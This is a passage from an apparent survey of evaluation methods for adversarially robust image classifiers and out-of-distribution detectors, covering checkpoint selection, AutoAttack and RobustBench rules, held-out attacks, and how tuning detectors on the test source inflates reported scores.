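An L∞ limit restricts the change to each pixel value. An L2 limit restricts the total length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its error rose by nearly 23 points.

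The checkpoints in the best-checkpoint column were chosen by their performance on the test set, a practice that had already affected a well-known comparison. The TRADES method had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took for a real advance over ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that the apparent advance came from stopping at an early checkpoint that performed well on the test set. In their own run, TRADES reached 44.1% at its best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. Ordinary adversarial training, with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper, reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint.

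To avoid choosing a checkpoint on the test set, one study held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. For a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself would have lowered this only to 46.7%.

A validation set of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint because bad choices are far worse than good ones, which is also why 100 labels were enough in test-time adaptation. If the correlation between two checkpoints' errors is 0.75, the standard error of their difference in accuracy on 1,000 images is about 1.1 points, far less than the eight points a bad choice can lose. Attacking 1,000 validation images after each pass over 49,000 training images adds roughly 2% to the computation if the training and validation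 attacks take the same number of steps.

Choosing the best checkpoint helps some methods more than others. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-made labels to the training data. Robust error then averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but was 40.2% at the best checkpoint. They attribute most of that gap to fluctuation rather than overfitting. The fluctuation is several times the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, so most of it reflects real differences between checkpoints, which could also show up on a validation portion.

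Robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training, remains a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it severe on CIFAR-10 when training permits changes of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes it to training images that the network cannot learn to classify robustly and whose noise it memorises instead. Shuffling the labels of these images left the decline unchanged, while shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. If the decline comes from memorised training noise, it should appear on any held-out images from the same distribution, which would explain why a small validation portion tracks it so well.

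Recent papers handle checkpoints differently. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images at every epoch, uses the results to stop training early, and uses stronger attacks for the final score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports two checkpoints for each method, the best on a held-out validation set and the last. Its new method, BETA-AT, performs about as well as older ones at the best checkpoint and much better at the last, because it does not overfit as training continues. Reporting only the last checkpoint would make this look like a large advance, but the two results together show that the main benefit is not having to stop early.

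### The rules of AutoAttack and RobustBench

A validation attack has to be cheap, because researchers run it many times. The final attack can be slower. AutoAttack, the set of attacks introduced by Croce and Hein, runs four of them in a fixed order:

1. The first follows the gradient of the usual error for 100 steps. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size.
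2. The second works in the same way but uses a measure of error that does not change when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. It tries to push each image into each of nine wrong classes.
3. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help.

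Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as misclassified if any attack succeeds. The attacks use the same settings for every network and dataset. The combination can be stronger than any single attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the four attacks separately, and 29.4% under all four together.

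Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic networks on whole test sets, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Eight had robust accuracy more than 30 points below the published figure. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel value, the one with the highest published figure fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. An older network from Madry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so it ranked higher in the retest.

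RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended networks. Each pixel value may change by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and a separate ranking limits the total length (L2 norm) of the change. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and publishes their indices. Repeating the attack with other random seeds changes the result by less than 0.02 points, so nearly all the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of test images.

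Submitters to RobustBench may use any architecture, training method and input resolution, as well as extra training data, which the leaderboard marks. They need a public paper and must normally share the network's weights. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often stop standard attacks without making a network more robust. The last exclusion rules out many defences that adapt during the test.

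The entry rules don't specify how submitters must choose a checkpoint or hyperparameters. Anyone can download the test images, so a submitter could use them to make all of these choices. The experiment by Rice and colleagues suggests that picking checkpoints this way gains a few tenths of a point, and a search over many hyperparameters could gain more. For comparison, the top two CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were 0.7 points apart.

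Anyone may design a stronger attack on a listed network, using the test images as much as they like, and the lower result goes in a column for the best known robust accuracy. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, which suggests a problem with the gradients. For one such network, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack found 18.5%. Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by using 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one.

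According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* adds results for ordinary networks, which RobustBench leaves out, to show how much a defence reduces clean accuracy.

### Keeping some attacks for the test

Networks on RobustBench are usually trained against the same kind of change that the test permits. This is within-source validation, with the attack type as the source. A high score is useful if attackers stay within the limit on changes to pixel values, but they may warp the image or add snow instead.

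In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) reserved six attacks for the test: L1 (a limit on the sum of the changes), elastic warping, JPEG damage, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped texture. All six use gradients to make the damage as harmful as possible. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of the flakes to mislead the network. Researchers may train on other attacks but should not train on these six.

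The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes with increasingly strong L∞ attacks. In the table, a score of 100 means a network withstands an attack as well as networks trained against that attack.

| Strength of L∞ attack in training | Score against L∞ | Mean score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
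| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A researcher who validates with L∞ attacks will choose a training strength of 16, which does 4.8 points worse than a strength of 4 on the held-out attacks. With L2 training, the strength that did best against L2 attacks also did best on the held-out attacks, with a mean score of 50.7. Validating on a familiar attack can therefore identify the best strength for held-out attacks, but a researcher cannot tell whether it has from the results on the familiar attack alone.

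This design left no unusual attacks for tuning a defence. A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), has 19 attacks that do not simply limit the change to each pixel. Eight are used only for scoring, and the other eleven can be used to choose a defence's hyperparameters, much like the four validation corruptions of ImageNet-C. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight test attacks, so it describes an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who could try all eight on every image would lower accuracy further.

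| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

The table shows that one number cannot measure both kinds of robustness. It does not show that adversarial training is useless, since the last network is much larger and had more training data.

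Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but for the ResNet-50 its advantage over L∞ training depends on one attack, JPEG. Under that attack, the L2 network scores 39.7% and the L∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%, so a different set of eight attacks could have reversed the order.

### Detectors of adversarial inputs

Some defences try to flag attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. These detectors learn from examples of attacks, so researchers have to divide the attacks, as well as the images, between training and test sets.

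*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced an influential detector, LID, based on how many directions the data seem to spread in around an image. For each layer of the network, it takes the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ from the image to its k nearest neighbours among 100 clean images and computes

LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

Neighbour distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give a value of 3.5, and distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 10.5. Attacked images tend to lie just off the region that clean images occupy, with neighbours at similar distances, so their values tend to be higher. A simple classifier combines the values from all layers.

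The researchers started with test photographs that the network classified correctly and put 80% in the detector's training portion before making a noisy copy and an attacked copy of each photograph. For most attacks, the noise was as large as the attack, which kept the detector from simply flagging every altered image. With CIFAR-10, this gave about 6,765 photographs for training and 1,691 for testing, each in three versions. If the researchers had shuffled the three versions separately, 96% of the test images would have had another version in the training portion.

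In one experiment the detectors trained and tested on the same attack. In another they trained only on the fast gradient method, the simplest attack, and faced four others in the test. BIM repeats small gradient steps. BIM-a stops once the network is wrong, and BIM-b always takes 50 steps. JSMA changes a few selected pixels, and Opt searches for a small change that fools the network. The table compares LID with a detector that measures uncertainty by how much the answer varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

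| Detector and training attack | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, same attack as test | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| LID, fast gradient only | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |
| Uncertainty, same attack as test | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| Uncertainty, fast gradient only | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |

LID lost up to eight points on unfamiliar attacks. The uncertainty detector was almost unaffected by three of them and failed completely on BIM-b. It had learned from the fast gradient method that attacked images make the network uncertain, but BIM-b pushes images so far into the wrong class that the network is more certain than usual. Reversing the detector's score would have given 0.973, the same as training on BIM-b. Uncertainty was equally informative in both cases, but the detector needed examples of BIM-b to learn that low uncertainty indicated an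 attack.

Even the unfamiliar attacks were not entirely held out, because the number of neighbours, k, was chosen to give the best average AUROC over all five attacks in the training portion. This probably made little difference, since LID's results changed little with k.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a detector that also depends on the examples used to tune it. It measures how far an image lies from the nearest class in each layer, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. It then takes a weighted sum of these distances, with weights learned from labelled validation images. Weights learned on one attack may not suit another, because the most useful layers differ between sources of images. For the DeepFool attack, earlier layers often work better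 than the last one.

Results on unfamiliar attacks are still limited by which attacks were tried. The LID paper also tested an attack designed to fool the network while keeping LID low. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images, but by the argument above, a failed attack proves little. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found weaknesses without such a specialised attack. LID performed less well when they varied how confident the network had to be in the wrong answer, which the LID paper had left for future work. It was also ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network.

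Rice and colleagues list several other detectors that later attacks defeated. In a more demanding test, evaluators would set the detector's alarm threshold on clean validation images, then attack the classifier and detector together on the test images. An image would count as a failure if any permitted alteration produced a wrong label without raising the alarm. The attacker could again tune freely on the test images.

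## What happens when an OOD detector is tuned on the source it is tested on?

Detectors of adversarial images can do worse on attacks missing from their training data, and OOD detectors can likewise do worse on datasets they were not tuned on. Early tests could not show this because researchers tuned a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and tested it on others from the same dataset.

### What ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector tuned

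ODIN measures how confident a network is in its top class, and flags the image if the confidence is low. It first divides the network's outputs f by a temperature T:

S = exp(f_max/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).

The temperature can change which of two images looks more familiar. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the outputs 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, and an outlier gives 5, 3 and 3. With T = 1, the dog scores 0.73 and the outlier 0.79, so the outlier looks more familiar. With T = 1000, the dog scores 0.3346 and the outlier 0.3338, so the dog correctly looks more familiar. At high temperatures, S depends almost entirely on how far the top output lies above the average of the others, so a single output close to the top one matters less.

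ODIN also changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S, the opposite of what an attacker does. This tends to raise S more for ID images than for outliers.

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that repeating the search for every dataset gives a separate ε for each OOD dataset in the benchmark. A user would have to know which kind of outlier to expect in order to pick the right value.

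Liang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by tuning ODIN on one OOD dataset and testing it on another. The table gives the share of outliers that ODIN accepted at the threshold where it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene images.

| Test outliers | Plain confidence | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
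| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

They concluded that the choice of tuning outliers seems unimportant. ODIN beats plain confidence by a wide margin in every row, but six of the seven tuning sets, two of which are random noise, led to the same setting (T = 1000, ε = 0.0014), so the table compares only two settings. Cropped LSUN led to ε = 0, with which ODIN accepted about twice as many outliers from three of the other sets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the chosen ε varied more, from 0.0018 to 0.0038, but the check covered only CIFAR-10.

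The Mahalanobis detector, which adds up an image's distances to the nearest class in several layers, has more settings to tune. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* describes a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers for each pair of datasets. One setting is the size of a nudge like ODIN's, picked from 11 values. The others are the layer weights, which come from a logistic regression trained to tell the ID images from the outliers, so the detector contains a small classifier trained on the same pair of datasets it is tested on.

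The same paper repeats the tuning with adversarial versions of ID images instead of real outliers. The table shows the share of outliers each detector catches with a ResNet while accepting 95% of ID images.

| ID data and outliers | ODIN, tuned on test source | ODIN, tuned on attacks | Mahalanobis, tuned on test source | Mahalanobis, tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
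| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The paper says that the Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance without real outliers, which is true for many of the 18 combinations of network and datasets but not for CIFAR-100 with this network. Its AUROC lead over ODIN also depends on the tuning data, shrinking from 12.6 points to 0.4 in the last row and growing from 4.5 to 12.4 for CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

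These drops don't isolate the effect of tuning on the test source, because attacked images may be poor substitutes for outliers. A cleaner test would tune on real outliers from a source not used for testing.

### OD-test: three datasets instead of two

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed such a test. Their procedure, OD-test, uses an ID dataset, a dataset of validation outliers and a dataset of test outliers:

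1. Split the ID data into training, validation and test portions, and build the detector on the training portion. For a detector based on confidence, this means training a classifier and leaving the threshold open.
2. Pick one OOD dataset for validation. Set the threshold and any other free parts of the detector so that it best separates these outliers from the ID validation portion.
3. Measure accuracy on the ID test portion together with each of the other OOD datasets in turn.
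4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other choice of validation outliers, and average the accuracies.

ID images and outliers count equally, so guessing gives 50%. Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and two kinds of random noise. They compared the usual evaluation on all 46 suitable pairs of datasets with OD-test on all 308 suitable triplets. (The triplets reuse the same few datasets, so they are far from 308 independent tests.)

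In general, the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the validation outliers were the most overrated by tests on the same source. The clearest case was an ordinary network trained to tell ID images from validation outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. When set to recognise nearly all the ID images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. ODIN, which has little freedom to adapt, did best on the larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy there stayed below 80%.

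OD-test measures accuracy at a threshold chosen on the validation outliers, so accuracy can fall because the threshold doesn't suit the new outliers or because the detector fails to rank them above ID images. Suppose all ID images score 0, all validation outliers score 10, and the threshold is 5. If new outliers all score 4, the detector misses every one and its accuracy is 50%, even though it still ranks every outlier above every ID image. A better threshold would fix this detector, but it wouldn't fix a detector that ranks the images incorrectly.

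### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang measured the damage to the ranking alone, using AUROC. They split the ID images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves tₐ and t_b. They then fitted each detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same images, B and t_b:

- The within protocol fits the detector on A and tₐ. Call the resulting AUROC w(t).
- The hold-out protocol fits it on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. Call the resulting AUROC h(t).

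The inflation is the average difference over the set 𝒯 of OOD datasets:

I = (1/|𝒯|) Σ over t in 𝒯 of [w(t) − h(t)].

Neither protocol uses any test images in fitting, so memorised images cannot explain the difference. The within protocol is a form of oracle selection.

Lee and Kang used 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, three times each, with six OOD datasets. They needed an untuned detector for comparison, and a strong one, since a weak one would make any fit look useful. They built it from an image's squared distance d_c to the average of each class c, after rescaling the network's features so that they vary equally in every direction:

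score = log(min over c of d_c) − log(variance over c of d_c).

An ID image is usually close to one class and far from the rest. If its distances are 2, 10 and 12, the minimum is 2 and the variance is 18.7, which gives a score of −2.2. An outlier with distances of 6, 7 and 8 is about equally far from every class and scores 2.2. On both benchmarks, this detector had a higher average AUROC than ten others, including four that used a constant chosen on the test data.

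They then fitted detectors of increasing complexity. "Summary numbers" in the table are 13 quantities such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two highest outputs. "All features" means the network's whole last hidden layer, which has 512 to 2,048 numbers in the ImageNet networks.

| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
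|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned reference | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 summary numbers, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 summary numbers, small network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| All features, small network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

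Under the within protocol, the linear fit on all features seems to beat the untuned reference by 9.8 points on ImageNet. That gain falls to 2.5 points when the test dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, holding out the test dataset turns an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1, so a researcher who used the within protocol would choose a detector that is worse than the untuned reference.

The difference is larger at the threshold where the linear fit accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold, it misses 5.0% of the ImageNet outliers under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100 it misses 26.2% and 79.8%, while the untuned reference misses 72.7%.

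One of the five ImageNet test sets, the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, gives independent evidence that the linear fit detects which dataset an image comes from rather than whether it is novel. The fit's average AUROC over the five datasets is 98.91%. The shortfalls from 100% therefore total 5.45 points, so the average on each dataset must be at least 94.5%. Yet Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of their sample from this dataset. A detector that responded only to the absence of ID objects would do no better than chance on those images, and its AUROC would be at most about 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 79%. A stricter definition that ignores background objects would raise this ceiling. The inflation for this fit is positive on all five datasets and largest on this one, at 15.1 points.

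### Sorting the class distances

The input to the fitted model affects inflation more than the number of parameters does, although the most complex fits show the most inflation. To test whether ordinary overfitting explains the inflation, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers as the input and enlarged the fitted model from 13 parameters to about 540,000. On ImageNet, the inflation rose only from 1.9 points to 3.6, and the held-out AUROC fell slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

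They suspected information about which known class an image resembles. Suppose outliers from dataset A tend to look like class 1, and outliers from dataset B like class 3:

| | Distances to classes 1, 2 and 3 | Sorted distances |
|---|---|---|
| Typical outlier from A | 6, 9, 9 | 6, 9, 9 |
| Typical outlier from B | 9, 9, 6 | 6, 9, 9 |

A detector fitted on A with unsorted distances can learn to flag inputs that are fairly close to class 1. That rule works on new images from A but fails on B. Sorting the distances keeps their values but removes which class each one belongs to, so a rule learned on A has to apply to B as well.

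Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to sorted and unsorted distances, with one more number, the squared length of the feature vector, added to both. The results were:

| Input | ImageNet, held out | ImageNet, inflation | CIFAR-100, held out | CIFAR-100, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 88.94% | 3.11 | 80.02% | 6.83 |
| Unsorted distances | 90.11% | 8.33 | 76.12% | 16.83 |

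Unsorted distances gave more inflation than sorted distances on all 17 architectures. Both inputs contain the same numbers and feed a model of the same size, so neither the amount of data nor the number of parameters can explain the difference.

A second control compared the 13 summary numbers, none of which identifies the class, with 13 random combinations of the features, which can identify it. Both versions had 13 parameters. Inflation was 1.9 points on ImageNet and 4.8 on CIFAR-100 with the summary numbers, and 10.9 and 20.4 points with the random combinations.

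A detector with a highly inflated score can still be worth using. On ImageNet, unsorted distances did slightly better than sorted ones even when the test dataset was held out, and the linear fit on all features had the best held-out result in the earlier table.

### Why the inflation is a length times an angle

We can predict the inflation for a linear detector with a short calculation. We place the average ID image at the origin of the rescaled feature space, and Δₜ is the vector from there to the average outlier of dataset t. We assume that ID images and outliers have the same spread around their averages, one unit in every direction.

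A linear detector measures how far each image lies along some direction v. The distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations, is

d′ = (v · Δₜ) / ‖v‖.

This is largest when v points along Δₜ, which is the direction that the within protocol finds. Then d′ = ‖Δₜ‖, the length of the arrow. The hold-out protocol instead finds the direction of Δ̄, the average arrow of the other datasets, weighted by their numbers of images. If θ is the angle between Δ̄ and Δₜ, the result is d′ = ‖Δₜ‖ cos θ. Subtracting one from the other gives

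d′ within − d′ held out = ‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θ).

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, the test dataset has Δₜ = (3, 0), and two other datasets of equal size have arrows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Their average is (1.5, 2), with length 2.5. The detector fitted on the test dataset reaches d′ = 3. The one fitted on the other two reaches

(1.5 × 3 + 2 × 0) / 2.5 = 1.8.

The cosine is therefore 0.6, and the gap is 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The reported AUROC is then 98.3%, but a user who encounters this dataset for the first time gets 89.8%. If the other datasets had pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the user would get 97.2%.

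This explains the effect of sorting. When the detector's inputs don't show which class an outlier resembles, different OOD datasets look alike and their arrows point in similar directions. Across all the inputs that Lee and Kang tried on ImageNet, the cosine averaged 0.91 for those that hide the class and 0.42 for those that reveal it. The number of inputs mostly affects the arrow's length, because each additional input can add to the distance between the two averages.

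With 13 inputs, for example, the random combinations separated the outliers less well than the summary numbers but inflated more. The summary numbers had an average length of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, while the random combinations had a length of 0.55 and a cosine of 0.403. Multiplying each length by one minus the cosine predicts gaps of about 0.18 for the summary numbers and 0.33 for the random combinations. The measured gaps were 0.17 and 0.41.

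Lee and Kang compared the formula with measurements for 25 kinds of input on the 11 ImageNet networks, which gave 274 comparisons after removing one duplicate. The rank correlation was 0.973 and the ordinary correlation was 0.975. Among inputs that hide the class, where the inflation varies less, the rank correlation was 0.844.

The 274 comparisons share 11 networks and five OOD datasets, so they carry less information than 274 independent tests would. Because the formula follows algebraically from its assumptions, the high correlation mainly shows that real features come close enough to satisfying them. This was not obvious, since outliers need not spread out in the same way as ID images. The formula describes the best possible linear detector with unlimited data. In the experiments, the measured gap was between three quarters and five thirds of the predicted gap. For the small networks,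 the formula is only an analogy.

The formula saves little work in practice, because computing Δ̄ requires images from several OOD datasets, and anyone who has those can run the hold-out protocol directly.

### Choosing one constant

Lee and Kang found no inflation when they followed the common practice of tuning a detector once, on the validation outliers designated by the OpenOOD benchmark, and using that setting for every test set. The detector they tuned has a single constant, α, and subtracts α times the variance of the class distances from the distance to the nearest class. When they chose α on the test dataset itself, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it on the validation outliers, the average inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and no ImageNet network moved by more than 0.28.

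The design makes a value near zero likely. For four of the five ImageNet test sets, both versions of the detector used a constant, α, tuned on other data, so the test set was effectively held out for both. The exception is the designated validation set, which is also one of the five test sets. The result therefore shows that tuning α on one unrelated dataset worked about as well as tuning it on four. It does not show that tuning on the test source is harmless.

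Tuning α also made little difference. With α chosen on the validation outliers, the detector reached 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.13% and 80.84% for the untuned reference.

### Which published comparisons are suspect?

The most doubtful results come from detectors that learned a direction in feature space, or a flexible combination of several scores, from part of each test dataset. Their reported gains could come mostly from recognizing the dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the true effect could be negative. Comparing such a detector with one that has nothing to tune is unfair to the simpler method.

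ODIN's advantage over plain confidence is probably real, because it remains in Liang and colleagues' tables when the tuning set changes. A lead of one or two AUROC points over an untuned detector would be less convincing, because choosing even one constant on the test source can produce a gap that large.

The Mahalanobis detector of 2018 is harder to judge. It learned its layer weights separately for each OOD dataset, but it uses only the distance to the nearest class, not the identity of that class. In Lee and Kang's experiments, the scores of linear fits on two to four numbers of this kind were inflated by 0.8 to 1.2 points on ImageNet and 2.0 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100. However, those numbers came from the end of the network. Earlier layers separate some OOD datasets better than the last one does, so the layer weights may offer another way to recognise a dataset. Lee and Kang did not include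 this detector or ODIN among their fits.

The study is also limited to two image benchmarks, and it fits only linear detectors and small networks of one design. The ImageNet networks were public, so only the CIFAR-100 results include retraining with different random seeds.

Inflation also depends on how many other OOD datasets are used for the held-out fit. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, inflation fell from 25.9 points with one dataset to 16.8 with five, as the held-out AUROC rose from 67.0% to 76.1%. The AUROC had not levelled off, so a larger and more varied collection of validation outliers might reduce the inflation further.

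## How can an OOD detector be tuned without the test outliers?

Researchers can tune a detector on real outliers from other sources, make substitute outliers from the training data, or pick a detector with nothing to tune. The OpenOOD v1.5 detection benchmark takes the first approach, although some of its tuning outliers come from datasets it also uses for testing.

### OpenOOD's three sets of outliers

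Zhang, Yang and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, for choosing hyperparameters with test data. Their benchmark has separate training, validation and test outliers. Methods such as outlier exposure learn from the training outliers, and researchers use the validation outliers to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. No class in the test outliers may appear in the training or validation outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, training and test outliers shared classes, so a method could learn to recognise the test classes directly.

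| ID data | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | The other 800 ImageNet classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
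| ImageNet | None | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard is the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Near outliers are harder to detect than far ones. For CIFAR, outliers are grouped as near or far by what the images show, and for ImageNet, by how well existing detectors do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes missing from Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, which left 597 classes of training outliers. Full ImageNet has no training outliers because it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test outliers.

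The benchmark divides the ID images too, holding out 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for tuning. This avoids a mistake that *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out in an earlier paper, which tuned and tested a detector on the same CIFAR images.

In all four rows, the validation outliers come from a dataset that is also one of the test sets. Tiny ImageNet is one of six test sets for CIFAR, but it makes up half of the near average. OpenImage-O makes up a third of the far average for ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet validation images show different classes from the test images. For OpenImage-O, Zhang, Yang and colleagues say only that they held out about a tenth of the images, and they do not name any classes. The benchmark therefore mixes within-source and held-out-source validation. Lee and Kang found no inflation on average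 when they chose a single constant this way, but they did not test the division on detectors with more settings.

The training outliers also resemble one of the test sets, Tiny ImageNet, even though their classes were kept separate. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on near outliers, while no other method exceeded 81.1%. On far outliers it reached 81.4%, lower than several methods that train without outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the near result to the similarity between the 597 training classes and Tiny ImageNet.

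The older detectors do much worse on this benchmark than in the papers that introduced them:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 66.0% |

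ODIN easily beat plain confidence in its original tests, even when tuned on a different dataset, but it does worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD. The Mahalanobis detector with several layers does worse than guessing on near outliers for CIFAR-100. Tuning may explain these results, but the networks and test sets also differ. The early tests included resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images with visible artefacts that made them easy to detect, and OpenOOD leaves these images out.

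### Noise and perturbed images as substitutes

A user who follows OpenOOD still has to find suitable outliers. Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets from the benchmark and compared their FPR@95 on each test dataset. The choice of tuning dataset could affect a detector's performance enough to change the ranking of detectors. They then compared three ways to tune without real outliers.

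Their comparison covers five detectors that use the activations, or outputs, of a late layer in the network. Three have one setting each:

- KNN measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image, and k is its setting.
- ReAct caps large activations at a chosen value.
- ASH keeps a chosen share of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

VRA has three settings. It sets activations below a lower limit to zero, adds a constant to those in the middle, and caps those above an upper limit. PLF reshapes the activations with three straight-line segments, which takes seven settings. (These counts take the layer as given. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, which also searches over layers, tries between 210 and 695 settings of KNN per network.)

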